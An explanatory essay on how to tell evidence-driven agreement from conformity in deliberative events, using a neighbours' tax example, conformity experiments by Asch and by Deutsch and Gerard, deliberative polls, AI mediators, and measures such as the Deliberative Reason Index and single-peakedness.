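# Judging Deliberation: Telling Agreement Based on Evidence from Conformity

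## Four ways a group can come to agree

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a question before forming a judgment or deciding. Governments, universities and technology companies organise it to find out what members of the public think once they have had a chance to learn about an issue and debate it. Organisers usually survey participants before and after, and many look for convergence, a fall in the spread of opinions. But convergence can happen in several ways, and the surveys alone are not enough to tell them apart.

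Suppose five neighbours discuss their town's proposed tax on second homes. At first, Ana, Bruno and Chloe support the tax, while Dan and Elif oppose it. By the end of the discussion, all five support it.

Perhaps they learned a fact. Dan and Elif opposed the tax because they thought it would apply to anyone who inherits a parent's house. The town clerk reads out a clause that exempts inherited houses for five years. None of the five knew about the clause, and it removes Dan and Elif's objection.

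Or perhaps nobody mentions the clause. Ana, Bruno and Chloe speak first, warmly in favor. Dan starts to object, notices that nobody is meeting his eye, and says he supposes it's fine. Elif, now the only one who hasn't agreed, says yes as well, though she and Dan both still think the tax is unfair.

Or a mediator sums up the evening as "a contribution from empty houses toward homes for local families". Dan and Elif dislike property taxes but find it hard to object to that description, so they say yes when they are asked again, even though the proposal is the same.

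Or suppose snow cancels the meeting. From home, each neighbour asks the same outside adviser, such as an AI model, and gets the same recommendation in favour. Dan and Elif send in forms marked yes.

In all four versions, the same two people switch from no to yes, so support rises from three in five to five in five, or 40 percentage points. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance (the usual measure of spread) falls from 0.24 to 0. The ten answers are identical in every version, so any statistic computed from them is identical too. A bigger sample would not help tell the versions apart, because a thousand such groups would all produce the same table.

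What the town can do with the result depends on how the group came to agree. If the clause changed minds, other residents who hear about it will probably change theirs too. This is evidence-driven convergence, in which people take in the same facts and arguments. If Dan and Elif gave way to the mood of the room, their support would disappear in a secret ballot. This is conformity, which means moving toward a position because others hold it, whatever reasons people give. Support that rests on the mediator's phrase may not last past the first tax bill. Five people who consulted one adviser without ever meeting show common-source convergence, so their five votes carry about as much weight as the adviser's one opinion. Whether any of these counts as a success depends on what the event was for. Real groups will also mix these causes, which the example separates artificially.

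### Polls, assemblies and AI mediators

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after a weekend of discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the steps. Organisers interview a random sample and send a balanced briefing document to those who agree to attend. At the event, participants alternate between small groups led by trained moderators and plenary sessions where they question a panel of experts and policymakers. They then answer the survey again, and organisers compare the results. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, for instance, agreement with continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose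 from 43 to 78 per cent. Those two figures have the same limitation as the neighbours' 3–2 and 5–0. Fishkin and Luskin also report that opinions within the small groups do not necessarily become more alike.

A citizens' assembly is more ambitious than a deliberative poll and much slower. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a report by the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), gives averages from data collected up to 2020. An assembly brought together 90 randomly selected people for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, while a deliberative poll brought together 226 people for 1.6 days. Assembly members hear experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and can ask for more evidence. They then weigh the options, draft recommendations and vote on them, most commonly by majority. They often add a minority report recording the views that did not win.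 The Irish assembly of 2016–2018 worked this way, and its recommendations led the government to call a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause. Because an assembly ends with a joint text, the agreement always includes somebody's choice of words.

An AI mediator is a language model that reads participants' opinions and drafts text meant to express what they share. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known one, the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model generates a batch of candidate group statements, perhaps 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a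 winner, in effect simulating an election. Participants then rank the leading candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to draft revised statements for another vote. One question takes about 15 minutes. Groups ended less divided than they began, as the neighbours did, and here too the cause still has to be established. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on their users' behalf, contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements and software groups the participants by their votes. Pol.is produces a map of the disagreement instead of a common text.

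### Two kinds of influence

In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that their colleagues used "group influence" as a label for different things. They proposed a division that researchers still use. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", as when a person goes along to be liked, to avoid ridicule or to meet an obligation. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but a person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or accept an opponent's claim without wanting to please him.

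Dan's embarrassment at the meeting is normative influence, and the clerk's clause is informational influence. The adviser's recommendation is also informational, though it all comes from one source. The mediator's phrase fits these categories less well, because it changed what Dan and Elif took the question to be, and it could have done so without their trusting anyone more or fearing anyone's disapproval.

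The division also applies within conformity as defined above. Someone who moves toward a position because others hold it may do so purely to fit in, or because he takes their support for it as a sign that it is true. The second motive is much easier to defend.

### Asch's lines

The classic evidence that people will side with a group against what they see comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Asch seated seven to nine male students in a classroom, showed them a line, and asked which of three others was the same length. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. The students called out their answers in turn. All but one were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat second to last, so he heard all but one of them before he answered. People who judge such lines alone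 make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 subjects facing a majority gave its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the majority's wrong answers, while some nearly always did.

Asch then varied the size of the majority. Subjects erred in 3.6 per cent of trials against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger majorities added little, and the rate against fifteen opponents was 31.2 per cent. A single ally mattered far more than the size of the opposition. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Even a dissenter who picked a line further from the correct length than the majority's reduced errors to 9 per cent. But when an ally gave correct answers for six trials and then joined the majority, the subject's errors rose back to about the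 level seen with no ally.

Answering privately also reduced errors. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) arranged for 14 subjects to arrive late, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask them to write their answers down while everyone else spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the public rate. This is the most useful comparison in the series, because the subjects heard the same majority and only the audience for their own answers changed. On those figures, roughly two thirds of the effect came from having to answer aloud. But the sample was tiny, and Asch thought it too small to establish the difference statistically. The answers were also not fully private, because all but one subject assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's.

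Deutsch and Gerard got a different split from a similar task with 101 students, each of whom had 24 chances to follow a wrong majority. Face to face, students followed it an average of 7.08 times. In another version, students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and watched lamps that a hidden accomplice controlled but that supposedly showed the others' answers. They followed the majority 5.92 times on average, only about a sixth less often. Taken at face value, this small drop suggests that most of the influence was informational. But some pressure to fit in probably remained, because the experimenters had led each student to believe that his answer lit up on the others' panels as that of "Subject No. 3", and many did not realise that the others could not have told whose it was. These two experiments do not settle how much of Asch's effect is social discomfort and how much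 is trust in other people's eyesight.

Deutsch and Gerard also found that a team prize for accuracy made students less accurate, which is more worrying for anyone who runs a deliberative event. The experimenters told some of the anonymous students that they were a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than double the figure for anonymous students who were not put in teams. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the rise to normative influence. The prize may also have made the others seem more careful and so more worth trusting, but the remarks about obligation favour Deutsch and Gerard's explanation. Commitment reduced errors. Face-to-face students who first wrote down and signed their own judgment averaged only 2.52, and an opening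 survey may give participants a little of the same protection.

Later studies have mostly confirmed Asch's findings, with somewhat lower error rates. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications. Their own replication, with 202 students in Bern, found a rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. They also put political questions to the same groups. When the planted members said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects agreed that they should, compared with 29 per cent when the planted members said no. Over five such questions the average gap was 38 points, though nobody offered an argument. Subjects answered aloud, so the figures measure what people will say in front of a group, not what they went on believing.

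Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, came closer to a real discussion. They asked students at Pennsylvania State University whether the university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Of 24 students who only read a fact sheet and the arguments, 2 changed their minds. Another 34 read the fact sheet and then spent at least half an hour in discussion with two to four people planted to argue the other side, and 13 of them had switched by the secret ballot at the end. About one in ten gave way aloud in the recorded discussion but kept their original view on the ballot. Another one in ten switched on the ballot but not aloud; one student told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to say so in front of it. The study was small, 16 of its participants came from a pilot without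 random assignment, and its breakdown of public and private change does not quite add up to the 13. Still, it suggests that a show of hands can understate persuasion as well as overstate it.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychologists present human nature, criticizes textbooks for tending to treat Asch's results as a story of weakness. It notes that about two thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, and that the task left room for honest doubt as well as fear of disapproval. Both points are fair, and Asch's own interviews support the second. Some subjects yielded because they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others did so to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results.

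### When following others is reasonable

The student who decided that the others were right was being reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard remark that with his eyes shut, he might have staked his life on their unanimous answer. They compare other people to a measuring instrument. Someone who has always found a gauge reliable will give its reading some weight against his own impression, without any wish to fit in.

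Suppose part of the neighbours' dispute has a right answer, such as whether the tax will bring empty houses back into use, and each neighbour, thinking alone, gets such questions right 70 per cent of the time. Each opinion then shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Dan starts with no leaning, works it out for himself and concludes no, but Ana, Bruno and Chloe have separately concluded yes. The odds in favour of yes are (7/3)³ × (3/7) = 49/9, about 5.4 to 1. That is a probability of 84 per cent, so Dan should change his mind even if nobody gives him a reason.

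Now suppose that Bruno and Chloe had no view and repeated Ana's. Only two judgments remain, hers and Dan's, and the odds are (7/3) × (3/7) = 1. Dan has no more reason to say yes than no, although he still hears three people disagree with him. Bruno may have done nothing wrong, since an undecided person can sensibly take a neighbour's word, but Dan would be mistaken to count Bruno's answer as a separate judgment. Many of the subjects who yielded to Asch's majority suspected that the others were "sheep" following whoever spoke first. They had a good reason to discount the majority and went along with it anyway, so it is hard to say they were weighing evidence.

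The calculation also overstates the evidence if all three asked the same adviser, because their errors would be correlated and their agreement would again be worth little more than one opinion. If they were guessing, or were themselves giving way to pressure, the 70 per cent figure would be too high. Once Dan has heard and weighed the reasons behind the three opinions, the headcount should move him much less, because he would otherwise count most of the same evidence twice. In practice an organiser rarely knows who copied whom, though secret ballots and statistical tests can give some indication.

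Part of the neighbours' question has no right answer of this kind, because whether it is fair to charge people more for a house they seldom use depends partly on what each of them values. Dan learns something about Ana from her yes, and it may be a good reason to ask her why, but it does not affect his chance of being mistaken the way her view about empty houses does.

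## Choosing what counts as success

Theorists disagree about what deliberation is for, so the neighbours' move from 3–2 to 5–0 is a success on some accounts and means very little on others. An organiser who picks an account after seeing the results can usually find one that the event satisfies. Choosing one before the first survey is safer, partly because the choice determines which questions the survey must include.

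### Consensus and its critics

The most demanding standard is agreement on what to do. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) trace its appeal to Rousseau's idea that if everyone agrees to a decision, nobody loses any freedom by obeying it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a law is legitimate only if it can win the agreement of all citizens in a properly constituted discussion. The philosopher Joshua Cohen asks whether an outcome "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". Both standards concern what people could agree to under good conditions. The neighbours' 5–0 is only a record of what five people said one evening, and if Dan said yes out of embarrassment, it meets neither standard.

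Even agreement is hard to measure. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) examined 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. The share of groups in full consensus ranged from 24 to 57 per cent, depending on the scoring rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted anything, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count their silence as assent.

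The political theorists Chantal Mouffe and Iris Marion Young object to making consensus the aim. Mouffe thinks that antagonism is a permanent part of politics, and that people who pursue a universal rational consensus can end up hiding coercion behind appeals to reason. She would rather opponents treat each other as adversaries who deserve respect. Young worries that when people are asked to put the common good first, the powerful tend to define it, and everyone else has to set aside their own concerns as selfish. Suppose Elif explains that she lives on the rent from her late mother's flat, and the chair asks her to think of the town as a whole. If she then says yes, the group has reached consensus by excluding her objection from the discussion.

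The usual reply is that people who live together have to act together. A town cannot both levy a tax and not levy it, so its residents need to agree at least on which options are open and how they will choose. Dryzek and Niemeyer point out that the critics accept something like this. Mouffe excludes differences that imply subordination, and Young wants discussion to follow fair rules and participants to appeal to justice rather than self-interest. The reply is sound, but it justifies much less agreement than Habermas had in mind.

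### Agreeing about the disagreement

Dryzek and Niemeyer call this more modest kind of agreement meta-consensus. Meta-consensus on values means accepting that the other side's values are legitimate, even if one would rank them differently. Meta-consensus on beliefs means finding the other side's disputed claims credible, and meta-consensus on preferences means agreeing on which options are acceptable and how those options relate to one another. Niemeyer and Dryzek later proposed meta-consensus as an ideal outcome of deliberation in *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007).

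One of their examples is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado among 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. The two sides realized they would not change each other's values. They still signed a text accepting that prevention had to suit people with "a range of moral perspectives". They consented to moral education in schools and to sexually explicit material for gay men, although one side or the other still objected to each. An evaluator who looked only at whether moral views converged would probably have called the dialogue a failure.

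Meta-consensus does not settle what to do, though, and it always excludes some views. Dryzek and Niemeyer would not extend it to Nazi values or crackpot science, but most cases are less clear, and Young's question about who decides what to exclude applies here too. People can also say that a view is legitimate just to be polite.

### Single-peakedness

Voting theory offers a way to measure one part of meta-consensus. Suppose Ana, Dan and Elif each rank three options: no tax, a low tax and a high tax. Dan's order is none, low, high. Ana's is low, high, none. Elif thinks a low tax would annoy everyone and raise no money, so hers is high, none, low. If they vote on two options at a time, each vote is 2–1: no tax beats the low tax, the low tax beats the high tax, and the high tax beats no tax. The winner depends on which pair the chair puts to the vote last. The Marquis de Condorcet described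 such cycles in 1785.

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Dan and Ana both fit the line none–low–high. Elif does not, because she prefers both ends to the middle. When everyone fits one line, majority voting cannot produce a cycle in which every option loses to another.

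Large groups almost never fit a common line perfectly, so *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, measures how close they come. Its measure is S = m/n, where n is the sample size and m is the size of the largest subset whose preferences are single-peaked on the same line. For the three neighbours, S is 2/3. If Elif decides that a low tax is better than none, S rises to 1 and the low tax beats both alternatives, although each neighbour still has a different first choice. Fishkin and Luskin write that deliberation may not bring participants into greater agreement, but it does help them agree on what they disagree about.

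S can look high even when it is close to its minimum. With three options, a set of people fits a common line whenever there is an option that none of them ranks last, since that option can go in the middle. At least one of the three options is last for no more than a third of the sample, so S can never fall below two-thirds. A score of 0.75 is therefore close to the worst possible, and scores for questions with different numbers of options are not comparable.

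A rise in S also has more than one possible explanation. Farrar and colleagues, who tested the effect of discussion on S in New Haven, suggest that participants may develop a shared understanding of the issue or may simply adopt the ordering conventional among political elites. Elif's original ranking was not irrational. She was judging the taxes by whether they would raise enough to be worth the trouble, while the others cared about how high they were.

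### The Deliberative Reason Index

The Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, measures whether people who share reasons also share preferences, and whether people who differ on one differ to a similar degree on the other. Niemeyer and Veri, in *Deliberative Reason Index*, explain how to calculate it. Before and after the event, participants rate a set of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank five to ten policies. For every pair of participants, the evaluator calculates how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, using Spearman's correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The size of the gap between the two correlations shows how inconsistent the pair is. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the whole calculation as one formula:

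DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

For example, Ana and Dan take a much shorter survey. Each ranks five statements by how much they agree with them, and their rankings match except that Dan swaps Ana's first with her second and her fourth with her fifth. Four statements are one place apart, so the squared differences add up to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. They also rank four policies. Ana's order is a high tax, a low tax, a limit on new holiday homes, and doing nothing. Dan's is the limit, the low tax, the high tax, and doing nothing. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.2. Ana and Dan care about almost the same things but back rather different policies, and the gap of 0.6 between their two correlations gives the pair a score of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2.

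Suppose that after the discussion Dan prefers the low tax, then the high tax, then the limit. The correlation for policies rises to 0.8, which closes the gap, so the pair scores 1. But a high DRI is also compatible with deep disagreement. Ana and Elif would score 1 if both their correlations were −0.6, because they would disagree about policy as much as about the reasons.

Twelve jurors in Queensland considered what to do about the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage rainforest. They arrived largely agreeing that the rainforest and reefs mattered but divided over the road. Niemeyer and Veri attribute this division to misleading claims in the public debate. The jurors' DRI rose from just below zero to 0.49. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted to close the road. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2023), Niemeyer,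 Veri and colleagues found that the index rose in 16 of 19 forums. In Uppsala, Sweden, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the index, because people would move toward the same policies without coming to share the reasons. That is true of pairs who start out consistent, but not of Ana and Dan. If Dan copied Ana's policy ranking to please her, their policy correlation would be 1, the gap would shrink to 0.2, and their score would rise from −0.2 to 0.6. The Bloomfield jurors started in a similar position, agreeing on considerations but not on policy. Niemeyer and colleagues' better argument is that pairs who kept disagreeing about both considerations and policy also became more consistent. This is hard to explain by conformity, so an evaluator should look at those pairs separately.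 Having participants fill in the surveys privately also helps.

The score depends heavily on the statements used. If they are so general that everyone can endorse them, the score may be high before anyone has deliberated, and if they omit an important consideration, it may be too low. The evaluator should also report how far apart people were at the start. Flechtner's groups of five language models began with about a third of the spread found in human assemblies, so even where their index rose, they had few real differences to reconcile. *deliberr* (2025), an R package, calculates the index and runs permutation tests on it.

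Flechtner also uses the index to question what the Habermas Machine has achieved. Participants rank its group statements highly, which shows that they find the wording acceptable, but they may not have understood one another's reasons. The model may instead have found a phrase that suited everyone. DRI surveys before and after the process could help to tell which happened.

### Private judgment and useful disagreement

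Fishkin's standard does not require agreement of any kind. A deliberative poll uses individual questionnaires to try to find the opinions people would hold "if they knew and thought more", in the words of Farrar and colleagues. Fishkin and Luskin define good deliberation by its procedure. The discussion should be informed, balanced and civil, and cover every view with significant support, and participants should judge arguments on their merits. If a discussion meets those conditions, a final 3–2 split is as good a result as 5–0.

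This suits questions on which people may reasonably differ. But a set of private opinions is not a decision. A questionnaire also cannot show whether people have thought through their answers, so the evaluator needs other evidence of how they reached them.

In a 2015 paper on deliberation and disagreement, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page argue that disagreement can be worth keeping. When people are solving a problem and can recognise a good solution once someone proposes it, they should converge on it. When they are making a prediction, they may do better to keep their different estimates and combine them.

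The reason is that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, a result Page has made well known. Suppose the tax will bring 30 empty houses back into use, and the neighbours guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60. Their squared errors average 300 and the variance of their guesses is 296, which leaves 4, so the group's average of 32 is off by only two houses. Suppose they then talk it over and all settle on 45. The average squared error falls to 225, because the two worst guesses have improved, but the group's estimate is now off by 15 houses because their errors no longer cancel out. Converging on 32 would have done no harm, and a sixth neighbour who guessed 500 would have added variety but made the average much worse.

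### Should rational people end up agreeing?

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who reason well must agree on the probability of an event. Suppose they have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. Each then learns something and updates to a new probability for the event, called a posterior. If their posteriors are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, then the posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they never tell each other what they learned.

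The proof depends on averaging. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ana puts the chance that the tax will work at 70 per cent and Dan puts it at 40. Consider all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. In every one of them Ana's estimate is 70 per cent, whatever she has privately learned, so the average across the whole set, calculated from the prior, must also be 70 per cent. The same reasoning for Dan gives 40 per cent. But both figures are calculated from the same prior over the same set, so they cannot differ.

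The theorem does not require people to start with the same prior. Suppose Bruno starts out 80 per cent confident that the tax will work and Dan 20 per cent. Both read a study whose findings are three times as likely if the tax works as if it doesn't. Bruno's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent, and Dan's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 per cent. Both have updated correctly, but Dan still thinks the tax will probably fail.

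The theorem concerns probabilities, so it does not cover differences in values. Ana and Dan could agree on every consequence of the tax and still disagree about whether it is fair. The theorem also requires common knowledge, a strong condition that people who fill in confidential questionnaires are unlikely to meet. So an evaluator cannot infer from lasting disagreement that someone has been irrational. Agreement does not prove rationality either, since people who conform also end up agreeing.

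### Why changing minds is not enough

Organisers often report how many participants changed their minds, partly because it is easy to count. However, Niemeyer and colleagues note that opinions can also shift through group polarisation, in which members push one another toward more extreme views. In the Uppsala study, opinion change did not distinguish the deliberating groups from the control group, but the DRI did.

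A lack of change can be a good sign, too. In a deliberative poll before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, voting intentions barely changed. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that Danes already knew the subject well after six earlier referendums on European matters. If success had meant changing one's mind, the best-informed participants would have been the least likely to succeed. An average can also stay the same while many people change their minds, if equal numbers switch in opposite directions.

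### Matching the criterion to the question

For a factual question, the best criterion is accuracy. The evaluator should collect private estimates before and after the discussion, compare them with the correct answer once it is known, and report both the error of the group's average and the typical error of its members. Unanimity is a poor substitute, since consensus did not track accuracy in Shao's simulated groups of language models.

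Questions about values have no agreed correct answer, so the natural main result is each person's private, considered judgment. Researchers can use the DRI, or ask participants directly about the other side's values, to check how well they understood the disagreement. If the neighbours remain split 3–2 on whether the tax is fair, but Dan can explain why Ana supports it and she accepts that his objection is reasonable, the discussion has succeeded.

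A binding decision needs an outcome, so the organiser should fix the voting rule in advance. Single-peakedness helps show whether a majority winner is meaningful, and asking the losing side privately can establish whether they accept the procedure and had a fair chance to put their option forward. Requiring unanimity is risky. Niemeyer and colleagues report that toward the end of British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform, members came under pressure to join a consensus that would carry more weight in the coming referendum. Organisers add to such pressure when they reward agreement itself.

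The neighbours' tax raises all three kinds of question. Their town should ask them separately how many houses the tax will free up, whether it is fair, and whether they will accept the result of the vote.

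## Measuring changes of opinion and gains in knowledge

The first deliberative poll brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime, and later deliberative polls have closely followed its measuring procedure. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) describe the steps in *Considered Opinions*.

The procedure starts with a baseline interview. Interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected voters face to face and invited them to Manchester only at the end. The order matters because people who know they will soon be discussing crime on television start paying attention to it. Opinions can change a lot before anyone meets, as they did in Europolis, a poll that brought citizens from across the European Union to Brussels in 2009. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) reports that participants' average rating of how serious a problem immigration was,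 on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.22 points between the first interview and the end of the event. Of that rise, 0.77 points came before they arrived. Some of the early rise may have come from the European election campaign, which can't be ruled out because nobody surveyed the control group at that point. But an organiser with only a first and a last survey could easily have credited the whole rise to the discussions.

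The baseline questionnaire includes many questions about policy because a single answer is an unreliable measure of what someone thinks. The Manchester questionnaire had 49 policy questions, most of them on five-point scales. Luskin and colleagues combined most of these into five attitude indices, on punishment, the police, suspects' rights, self-protection and the social causes of crime. To build an index, the evaluator first reverses some answers so that a high score always means the same thing. Someone who gives 4 to "send more offenders to prison" and 2 to "send fewer people to prison" has taken the same side twice, so the 2 becomes a 4. The evaluator then averages the answers and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives this person a score of 0.75. An index can hide changes in opposite directions. The Manchester participants came to value the right to silence more, but they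 also agreed more strongly that court rules should favour the accused less.

The same questionnaire includes factual questions. At the end of the weekend, participants fill it in again, confidentially and on their own. The format should stay the same, since people may tell an interviewer something that they would not write down. Many organisers also return later to see which changes have lasted, as they did after ten months in Manchester and after two months in Europolis.

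### Net change, gross change and spread

Net change is how far the group's average, or the percentage in favour, moves. Gross change is the share of people whose answers moved in either direction. Change in spread is how much the variance rises or falls. Suppose ten people rate the second-home tax from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), before and after a discussion.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Mean | Variance |
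|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| After | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |

Although net change is zero, five of the ten people changed position. Four changed side, if moves into or out of the neutral middle count, and only C and G crossed from one side to the other. These are the three ways Luskin and colleagues count gross change. The variance fell, so the group converged, but the mean can also stay the same when a group moves apart. If C and D had moved to 1 and G and H to 5, and no one else had moved, the mean would still be 3 but the variance would have risen to 3.2.

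In Manchester, average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79, yet 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time.

Gross change is easy to over-interpret, because people often answer the same question differently on two occasions without reconsidering anything. Luskin and colleagues calculate that the share crossing from one side to the other could hardly exceed 30 per cent, which makes the figures in the twenties they found on some questions look remarkable. But their illustration assumes that some people still pick sides at random at the end, and those people account for 12 of the roughly 30 points. Measuring gross change in a control group as well would show how much of the movement is noise, but Manchester had no control group.

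### Writing and scoring the knowledge questions

A factual question is useful only if both sides accept the answer. Luskin and colleagues measured knowledge with eight such questions and grouped three claims that were more debatable, such as whether prison hardens criminals, with the opinions. If they had scored that claim as knowledge, anyone who came to agree with the reformers would have appeared to learn something. The eight questions were true-or-false, four about the legal system and four about British politics in general. Participants scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "don't know".

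Scoring knowledge by the share of correct answers rewards guessing. Suppose 100 people know nothing about a question with two possible answers. In the first survey, 60 of them tick "don't know" and 40 guess, so about 20 get it right. After a weekend on the subject, they all feel they ought to have an answer, so all 100 guess and about 50 get it right. The score rises by 30 points although nobody has learned anything. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives about zero both times. Luskin and colleagues tried a correction of this kind and found it made very little difference to their analysis. However, this correction treats every wrong answer as a guess, when some people are confidently mistaken.

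If a question repeats a line from the briefing, a correct answer may show only that someone remembers the line. It helps to ask about relevant facts that the briefing leaves out, and about a few unrelated subjects, where scores should not rise much. The evaluator should also check whether the facts tested favour one side. Participants in Manchester could score by knowing that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe, and more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community put together. Both facts help the case against prison more than the case for it. A fairer quiz would include facts that are awkward for each side.

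Short quizzes are also crude measures, and one bad question can shift the result. With seven questions, each is worth 14 points, and a person who starts with six right can gain only one more. The Manchester organisers asked whether a person could be on the electoral register in two places, which is allowed, although voting twice is not. They later decided that this was close to a trick question and dropped it. The overall gain was then 9.7 points, compared with 7.9 if they had kept the question and 10.9 if they had counted the opposite answer as correct. The difference is small, but an evaluator who makes such choices after seeing the data can influence the result, so it is better to test the questions on other people first.

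### What happened in Manchester

The participants resembled the interviewees who stayed at home. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of 102 measures, where chance alone would produce about five, but most of the differences were small. The main exception was that participants knew more before the event began. On five of the eight factual questions, they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

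Participants learned a good deal about the subject of the weekend. The average score on the four legal questions rose from 53 to 71 per cent, while scores on general politics stayed flat. The share who correctly answered the question on the prison population rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share who correctly answered the one on life sentences rose from 20 to 58 per cent. These were the only two questions to which the right answer was "true". Of the six whose answer was "false", only the one on jury trials showed a rise. Participants might have produced that pattern by becoming more inclined to tick "true", but the other scores would then have fallen by far more than the few points they did. The life-sentence figure still deserves some caution, because 58 per cent is not far above the score expected if everyone had guessed.

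Opinions also changed, with significant net shifts on 35 of 52 questions about policy and its factual premises. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on the five-point scale, and support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Luskin and colleagues describe the participants as starting out very punitive and ending up somewhat less so.

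Participants' opinions grew further apart on four of the five indices, as measured by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). On punishment, it rose from 0.157 to 0.180, while participants became more lenient on average. The exception was the social causes of crime, where they converged on the importance of families, schools and less violent television.

### Information against the small group

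Luskin and colleagues then asked whether participants had changed their opinions because of what they learned or because of the small groups they sat in. They first checked whether opinions within each group had converged, as they should have if members were simply conforming. Across the 20 groups and five indices, opinions converged in 53 of the 100 combinations and spread out in the rest.

The main analysis was a regression, which estimated how far each of several factors predicted a participant's movement on an index while holding the others constant. The factors included the participant's final quiz score and the distance between their starting opinion and the average of the other group members. On four of the five indices, people who got all seven questions right moved further in the direction of the overall shift than people who got none right, by between 7 and 10 per cent of the scale.

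Much of the effect of distance from the group, which at first looked even stronger, was an artefact. People who start near the end of a scale have more room to move inwards than outwards, and are likely to drift towards the middle by chance. When Luskin and colleagues separated the starting opinion from the group's average, the group's average had a significant effect on only two indices. Moving from the lowest to the highest observed group average made a difference of about 4 per cent of the scale. They concluded that opinion change depended very modestly on the small groups and rather more on learning.

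That comparison favours learning because it measures the effect of knowledge from a score of zero to a perfect score, but measures the effect of the groups only over the range that occurred in practice. A participant with six correct answers moved only about 3 per cent of the scale further than one with three, a difference no bigger than the group effect.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

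Even a strong link between learning and changing one's mind would not show that learning caused the change. Suppose that half of 100 participants pay close attention all weekend. Of these 50 attentive people, 40 learn a certain fact and 30 change their minds, at the same rate whether or not they learned the fact. Of the 50 inattentive people, 10 learn the fact and 5 change their minds, again at the same rate whether or not they learned it. Altogether, 25 of the 50 people who learned the fact changed their minds, compared with 10 of the 50 who did not learn it. Those who learned the fact were two and a half times as likely to change their minds, even though it had no effect on anyone.

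Attentive people notice facts, but they also notice which speakers other participants admire and what the organisers seem to hope for. Someone can also warm to a policy first and then remember the facts that support it.

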